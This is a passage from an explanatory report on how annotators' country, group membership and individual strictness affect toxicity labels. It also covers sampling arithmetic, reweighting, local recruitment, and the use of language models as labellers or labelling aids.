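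| 5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 31% | 83% |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.0055 | 0.05 | 90% | over 99.9% |

With five annotators, chance differences between people matter more than country, but a country effect can already be visible. In CREHate, which also used panels of five, Lee and colleagues found that culturally distant countries agreed significantly less often than random groups, while closely related countries agreed more often. With 100 annotators, country accounts for nine tenths of the remaining variance. Hiring more people from the same country gives a more precise average, but only of that country's opinion.

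The country part of the variance shrinks only if researchers add countries. If the 100 annotators came from five countries chosen at random, 20 from each, the variance would be 0.05 ÷ 5 + 0.55 ÷ 100, or 0.0155, compared with 0.0555 if they all came from one country.

Researchers in other fields use the same arithmetic in what they call a decision study, to plan how many people or items they need. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) applies it to a test in which three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Removing one of the three raters could change which model came first. Adding sentences would not have made the ranking reliable, because the same three people would have rated them. Similarly, adding annotators from the same country can't make up for having only one country.

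When a toxicity dataset has only three annotators per post, individual differences may still dominate the label of any one post. But a model learns from thousands of posts, and if many different people label them, strict and lenient annotators roughly balance out, while the effect of country pushes every label in the same direction. This balancing works less well when a few people do most of the labelling, as often happens on crowdsourcing platforms.

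Even a small difference between countries can change many labels. Suppose a large panel in each country rates every post in the invented dataset, and a post counts as toxic if its average rating is above a fixed cut-off. If the average ratings follow a bell curve and 16% of posts pass the cut-off in an average country, about 26% will pass in the strict country and 9% in the lenient one. The strict country would label almost three times as many posts toxic as the lenient one, although country accounts for only 5% of the variance in single ratings.

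The real figures from Davani and colleagues give a similar result. Country and region together account for 3.6% of the variance, and individual differences for 39.5%. Averaging ratings from 11 annotators in one country would bring the contribution of individual differences below that of country and region. The residual raises the number needed, but 27 annotators would be enough even if it made up all the rest of the variance. Country would therefore start to matter more than the other sources of variation somewhere between 11 and 27 annotators. Given how widely the ratings spread, a share of 3.6% means that a typical country's average was about a quarter of a point from the overall mean on the five-point scale.

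### Datasets from a single country

Much of the evidence that demographics matter little comes from American annotators. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) calculates how much of the variance in ten sets of ratings can be explained by the information recorded about the annotators. The table shows the five sets that concern toxicity, offensiveness or social bias.

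| Dataset | Where annotators lived | Explained by annotators' characteristics | Explained by the post | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, 2022 | United States | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | United States | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2021 | United States | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | United States and Canada | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
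| Santy and colleagues, hate speech | 87 countries | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% |

The highest figure is for the Kumar dataset, which recorded people's attitudes and media habits as well as their demographics. Similar information explained 71.9% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, but it seems to explain little about how someone rates a particular comment. Part of the unexplained variance is probably inconsistency, since participants in Abercrombie and colleagues' retest changed more than a quarter of their labels.

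Four of the five datasets can't show how much country matters. If all annotators are American, every rating contains the same country effect, and the model can't separate it from the overall mean. An average rating of 2.3 could come from a world average of 2.0 and an American effect of +0.3, or from a world average of 2.6 and an American effect of −0.3. The Social Bias Inference Corpus includes a few Canadians, but two similar countries don't represent the world. The figure for Santy and colleagues' volunteers combines all the recorded characteristics, so it doesn't isolate the effect of country either.

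The same limit applies to the prediction experiments. Orlikowski and colleagues used only annotators from the United States in both papers, and acknowledge that the results may not hold elsewhere. Zhang and Çöltekin's two datasets are American too. A finding that age and education explain little among Americans doesn't show whether Americans and Indians give the same labels.

Even studies of several countries can estimate only roughly how much of the disagreement is due to country, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of countries, not the number of people. With 21 countries, an estimate of 2.9% would be compatible with a true share between roughly 1.7% and 6%, even if the researchers had measured each country's average perfectly. With five countries, the true variance between countries could be from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate.

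One unusual country can also change the result. Davani and colleagues tested whether people in countries culturally similar to the United States find fewer comments offensive. The relationship was not significant across all 21 countries (p = 0.18) but became significant when China was excluded (p = 0.005).

### Posts that countries read differently

The additive model assumes that a strict country is equally strict about every post. But countries can disagree over particular posts and still have the same average. Suppose panels in Britain and Pakistan rate the cricket post and another post with an insult that only Pakistanis recognise:

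| | Cricket post | Local insult | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel in Britain | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Panel in Pakistan | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

The two panels disagree completely, but their averages are equal, so the country effect is zero. The model would include all of the disagreement in the residual, along with careless clicks.

Researchers can capture this by adding a component for each combination of post and country. Like the country component, it is the same for all annotators from the same country, so hiring more of them doesn't reduce it. Suppose that it accounts for 0.05 of the 0.35 residual in the invented dataset. With 100 annotators from one country, the variance is then 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.50 ÷ 100, or 0.105, nearly twice the earlier figure. Estimates of the country component alone, such as the 2.9% above, may therefore understate how much country matters.

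Maurer and colleagues found signs of such combinations in D3CODE. They split its annotators at random into two halves and analysed each separately. Only one annotator characteristic, the moral value of care, had an effect of its own in both halves; no country did. But about 40% of the effects that survived were combinations of annotators' characteristics and the kinds of words in a comment. In one half, for example, abusive words affected Egyptians' ratings differently from Americans', although this did not recur in the other half.

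The absence of separate country effects does not contradict the regional differences Davani and colleagues found, because each half had only about 2,150 annotators and the model selected from hundreds of possible effects while shrinking weak ones towards zero. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, so a single sample of annotators is weak evidence for how people in a particular country read a particular kind of post.

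To estimate these national readings, researchers need several annotators from each country to rate every post. If only one person from Pakistan rates the cricket post, they can't tell whether the rating reflects how people there use the word or just that person's opinion.

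## Recruiting elsewhere, reweighting and using language models

No crowdsourcing platform can supply several annotators from every country. Prolific does not accept residents of Pakistan or Nigeria, for example, and Mechanical Turk has closed. Researchers have tried to get around this by hiring people locally, by giving more weight to the labels of underrepresented groups, and by using language models in place of people.

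### Native speakers for 15 African languages

The *AfriHate* team needed labels for tweets in Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Mechanical Turk and Prolific lacked annotators for these languages, so the team recruited and trained native speakers. For each language, it put another native speaker in charge of quality.

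Local knowledge helped even before labelling began. Native speakers suggested search terms, and social media influencers asked their followers to send in more through an anonymous form. In a pilot round, most of the Hausa tweets were still harmless, because some search terms had different meanings in different parts of Nigeria. *Aboki* means "friend" in the north but can be an insult in the south. A panel described only as "Nigerian" could therefore disagree about this word for the same reason that a panel from Lahore and Leeds could disagree about "Paki".

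Between three and 11 people worked on each language, 78 in total if nobody worked on two. Agreement ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. These figures aren't directly comparable with CREHate's alphas of 0.34 to 0.46, because the team used a version of kappa that assumes chance would spread the labels evenly over the categories. For the ten invented posts in the first section, it would give (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, while alpha was 0.41. In some languages, native speakers had picked out likely hateful or abusive tweets beforehand, which the team believes raised agreement.

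The annotators earned more than the minimum wage, but the paper gives no total cost. The project received a grant from the Lacuna Fund, which supports datasets for underserved regions, so a team without such funding might struggle to repeat it.

Recruiting annotators by language also only partly determines which countries they represent. Swahili is spoken in at least seven countries, from Kenya to Mozambique, but the Swahili tweets had five annotators.

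### A few trained people or a large crowd

Other teams that hire outside the big platforms also tend to use very small panels. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built test sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts consulted each country's laws to decide which groups to cover, so only the Philippine and Vietnamese tests include people living with HIV. Language models drafted translations of English templates, native speakers corrected them, and 12 annotators with training in linguistics, three per language, checked the resulting sentences.

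These annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.85, but the team had designed the sentences to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless. It then kept only the 13,579 of 16,415 sentences that all three annotators labelled as intended and considered natural. The test can therefore show whether a model handles clear cases in Thai, but not where Thai people disagree with each other or with Americans.

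*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) keeps the disagreements between annotators. It contains just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, labelled by three people per language who saw each comment within its thread. Experts labelled the English and Dutch comments, and students labelled the Arabic, German, Spanish and Turkish ones. On whether a comment was potentially toxic, the experts' agreement was 0.35 in English and 0.32 in Dutch, while the students' ranged from 0.32 in German to 0.60 in Turkish. The students showed no sign of being less consistent than the experts, although each group read different comments.

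The Arabic annotators came from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan, and one person per country is too few to separate national usage from personal taste.

Strict and lenient annotators also don't balance out in a small panel as they do in a large crowd. With the previous section's invented figures, the variance of three people's average strictness is 0.20 ÷ 3, or 0.067, however many posts they label, which is more than the variance of 0.05 between countries. Seven of the *AfriHate* languages had exactly three annotators, so if the Hausa labels were stricter than the Twi labels, the difference could come from the temperaments of the six people who labeled them.

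A team can reduce this problem without paying for more labels. If 30 people replace the three and each labels a tenth as many posts, every post still has three labels, but the variance of the panel's average strictness falls to 0.0067. The extra cost is in finding and training 27 more people. If the team can't do that, three local annotators are still better than none, because 300 Americans probably wouldn't know what *aboki* means in either half of Nigeria.

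### Matching annotators to the people a post attacks

Researchers can also recruit by group within a single country. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) hired 828 US residents on Prolific to rate 6,822 posts about women and about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. They aimed for six annotators per post, three from the group it mentioned (the ingroup) and three from outside it. The posts came from a collection of machine-generated text, and for 4,302 of them a language model also wrote a short conversation around the post.

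The two panels' labels differed on 27.5% of the posts. When they differed, outsiders usually saw harm that the ingroup did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that the ingroup saw. As in CREHate, part of this disagreement must be due to chance. If 80% of people in both groups would call a post toxic, the majorities of two panels of three people would differ 19% of the time.

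The team then trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 posts, with the ingroup's labels as the correct answers:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outgroup only | 72.3% |
| Both groups combined | 74.9% |
| Ingroup only | 75.2% |

Training on any of these labels produced most of the improvement. Suvarna and colleagues recommend ingroup labels as the standard, but these beat the combined labels by just two posts. They beat outgroup labels by about 19 posts, partly because the test rewards a model for agreeing with the ingroup. Including the targeted group seems to help a little, but leaving out everyone else makes almost no difference.

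The method also depends on who is in the worker pool. The source collection covered 13 groups, and the team chose eight partly because Prolific had enough members from them. A team that wanted Dalits living in India or Fulani living in Nigeria would find none there. It could recruit Muslims in the United States, but they might judge a post attacking Muslims in India differently than Muslims in India would.

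People in a targeted group don't necessarily agree with each other either. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues recruited Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to label texts that contained a slur against their own group. They selected 100 texts per slur, and 21 people completed the task. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the homophobic f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Low agreement is unsurprising for words that some members of each group have reclaimed. The annotators came from professional networks in AI, so a broader sample might disagree even more. With agreement this low, two panels of three people from the same community could easily reach different majority labels.

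### Weighting the labels that exist

Survey researchers often correct lopsided samples after the fact. They give each respondent a weight, so that people from underrepresented groups count for more:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Suppose a tool will serve two regions, and 100 annotators have labelled the same post:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
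| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Annotators | 90 | 10 |
| Weight per annotator | 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44 | 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6 |
| Annotators who find the post toxic | 27 (30%) | 8 (80%) |

Without weights, 35 of the 100 annotators find the post toxic, so the majority label is "not toxic". Weighting raises the share to 60% (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80%), which changes the label to "toxic".

The new label is closer to what the two regions think, but it depends heavily on ten people. If two of the eight annotators in region B who chose "toxic" changed their minds, the weighted share would drop to 48% and the label would flip back. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish expresses this loss of precision as an effective sample size:

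(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights = 100² ÷ (90 × 0.44² + 10 × 6²) ≈ 26

The 100 weighted labels are therefore about as informative as 26 labels from a sample with the right proportions. Hiring another 1,000 people in region A would raise the effective sample size only to about 28, while hiring ten more in region B would raise it to about 51.

Real toxicity datasets rarely have 100 labels per post. If three annotators drawn at random from this pool label each post, 73% of posts will have no label from region B, so reweighting can't add region B's views to those posts. A model trained on the whole dataset could still learn something from region B's labels on the other posts.

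Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple version of this method, copying the underrepresented group's labels until the proportions were right. They used 3,000 English tweets and simulated two equally common types of annotator, one more likely than the other to find a tweet offensive. A representative dataset had six labels of each type per tweet. An unbalanced dataset had six from the lenient type and three from the strict type, and they corrected it by duplicating those three.

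For offensive language, a model trained on the lopsided labels misjudged what share of annotators would find a tweet offensive, and it did worse the further apart the two types were. A model trained on the corrected labels did about as well as one trained on representative labels. However, all the models had similar F1 scores, so a team that checked only yes-or-no predictions would have missed both the problem and the improvement. For hate speech, which was rarer, the correction did not clearly help except on tweets that had divided the original annotators.

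This test favored the method because every tweet had three labels from the underrepresented type, and those three simulated people were typical of their group. Ten real annotators in region B might all be students, and so not typical of the region.

Weighting also requires groups that label posts differently. If regions A and B would label posts in the same way, the weights reduce the effective sample from 100 to 26 without correcting anything. The studies in the previous section suggest that weighting by age or education may often have this problem. Country is more promising, at least for posts that people in different countries are known to read differently.

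Reweighting can't repair a coverage gap. If a region had no annotators, there would be no labels to weight, and the formula would divide by zero. A researcher could give India's weight to Indian emigrants in Britain, but this assumes that they label posts as people in India do. If they don't, a large weight would magnify the error.

### Language models in place of local annotators

Language models can label text cheaply in places where no platform has workers. *AfriHate* tests how well their labels match those of local native speakers. The 2024 model GPT-4o had an average F1 score of just over 60 out of 100 when it received only definitions, and just over 70 with 20 labelled examples. A much smaller model trained on the native speakers' labels scored 78. GPT-4o's scores with definitions alone ranged from 46 for Tigrinya to 75 for Yoruba.

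The order was reversed for hateful tweets in Yoruba, where GPT-4o scored 53 with 20 examples and the best trained model in the same comparison scored 12. The trained model probably scored so low because the whole dataset had only 150 such tweets. General-purpose models may therefore be most useful where local labels are scarce. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o in all 15 languages, though these results can't show by how much.

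When no local annotators are available, researchers may have to choose between a model and a panel of foreigners. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) compares the two on 12 Korean comments, chosen because they required cultural knowledge. Three non-Koreans scored an average of 0.22 out of 1, while GPT-4o scored 0.67. With notes explaining the cultural background, the non-Koreans' average rose to 0.61 and GPT-4o's score to 0.92. Twelve comments are far too few for a general conclusion, but the result suggests that a model may sometimes be a better substitute for Korean annotators than people from elsewhere.

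Researchers have also tried to adapt models by naming a country in the prompt, but this did little to help in the CREHate and meme studies. Even with a better prompt, one model could not replace a panel of people. A researcher could ask it to answer as 100 different Singaporeans, but any error in the model's representation of Singapore could affect all 100 answers. Averaging more answers would not reduce such an error, just as it does not reduce the country component described in the previous section.

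### The TikTok experiment

The most favourable evidence for model labels comes from one country. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and looked for hostility towards immigrants. Six Prolific workers living in Germany labelled 5,000 comments for $416, including fees. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments about immigration for $28.

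Both answered the same two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The researchers then trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested the classifiers on comments with three or six human labels each. They repeated this with four underlying language models. The table shows the model where GPT-5.2's labels helped most and the one where they did worst. The score is F1, averaged over the two categories.

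| Source of training labels | Comments | Labelling cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels than on the human labels, which cost about ten times as much. However, the human labels were at a disadvantage because only one worker labelled each training comment, and agreement between workers was modest, with an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49. Three labels per comment would have given the classifiers more reliable examples but tripled the cost.

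GPT-5.2's mistakes were systematic. It labelled comments about border control hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, perhaps because it did not distinguish criticism of a policy from hostility to migrants. The topic was too small to affect the overall scores. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong, so a moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases would catch fewer of their errors.

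The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 can replace German crowdworkers for much of this task. It can't show whether the model could replace Nigerians, because the workers who gave the correct answers all lived in Germany. Finding out would require labels from Nigeria, but not necessarily many. A team could hire people there to label a test set of about 1,000 posts, then use a model to label the training set if it did well enough on the test.

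*ToxiREX* used people to label its test set and GPT-4o to label about 125,000 training comments. GPT-4o had also selected the threads, discarding the roughly 90% in which it found no toxicity. If it failed to recognise a Turkish insult, comments containing that insult were less likely to reach the Turkish annotators. Filtering with a model can therefore leave out unfamiliar insults, just as searching with a list of terms can.

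### People who see a model's suggestions

Teams might hope to combine the speed of models with the judgement of local people by asking annotators to review a model's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 Prolific workers, though their task was to identify themes in community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, not to judge toxicity.

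When workers labelled quotes from New York conversations without help, their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap was 81% to 87%. If the researchers had treated these assisted labels as the correct answers, GPT-4's average F1 score would have risen from 0.47 to 0.79, even though its own labels had not changed. The suggestions did not save time.

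In a study of several countries, suggested labels could hide the differences researchers want to find. If annotators in Lagos and Leeds saw the same suggestion for each post and mostly accepted it, the two countries would appear to agree. Annotators should therefore label each post before they see any suggestion.

### Workers who use chatbots

Crowdworkers can also consult a model without telling anyone. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Participants had to live in the United States and have an approval rate above 98%. The researchers recorded copying and pasting, and asked people at the end whether they had used AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

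These figures concern written answers, and people have less reason to use a chatbot when they only need to click "toxic" or "not toxic". Only 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the survey text, compared with 91% of other participants. Current chatbots all answered it correctly, so many of the suspected AI users probably clicked an answer themselves without reading carefully. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or using several accounts.

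Researchers often don't know which signs of language model use to look for. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some from a language model. Nearly two thirds of those 44 took unusually fast work as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, people suspected of using a language model took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

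No study described here measures how often workers use chatbots to label toxicity. Workers in different countries who do so may submit the same model's opinion, which would make their countries look more alike. A short written question in a toxicity task could catch some of them. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI answers described it as a sphere or spherical, while most other people wrote "round" or "circle".

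### What documentation lets other people check

Few of these problems are visible in a dataset that contains only posts and majority labels. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement, a standard description of whose language it contains and who annotated it. Pei and Jurgens cite a 2020 review by Bertie Vidgen and Leon Derczynski, who found detailed information about annotators for only 12 of 63 offensive language datasets.

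Different records allow different checks:

| What the team publishes | What others can check |
|---|---|
| Every individual label, with an anonymous number for each annotator | Whether a few people did most of the work, and how strict each of them was |
| Each annotator's country of residence and nationality | Whether countries differ, and whether emigrants stand in for residents |
| Platform, filters and dates for each country | Whether a difference between countries could be due to recruitment |
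| Where the posts come from and how the team selected them | Whether the annotators know the places the posts are about |
| Every step that used a language model | Whether a model chose the posts or influenced the labels |

If a dataset includes individual labels and the annotators' countries, a later team can apply its own weights, for instance to adapt the dataset for a tool that will mainly serve India. *AfriHate* includes individual labels, and the *ToxiREX* paper describes its annotators' demographics, expertise and personal experience of toxic language.

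Publishing such details can compromise annotators' privacy, especially in small local panels. If a dataset has only three annotators for a language, colleagues may recognise them from their ages, genders and home countries. A team can omit age and gender and still publish each person's country and labels, which are enough to compare countries and apply weights.
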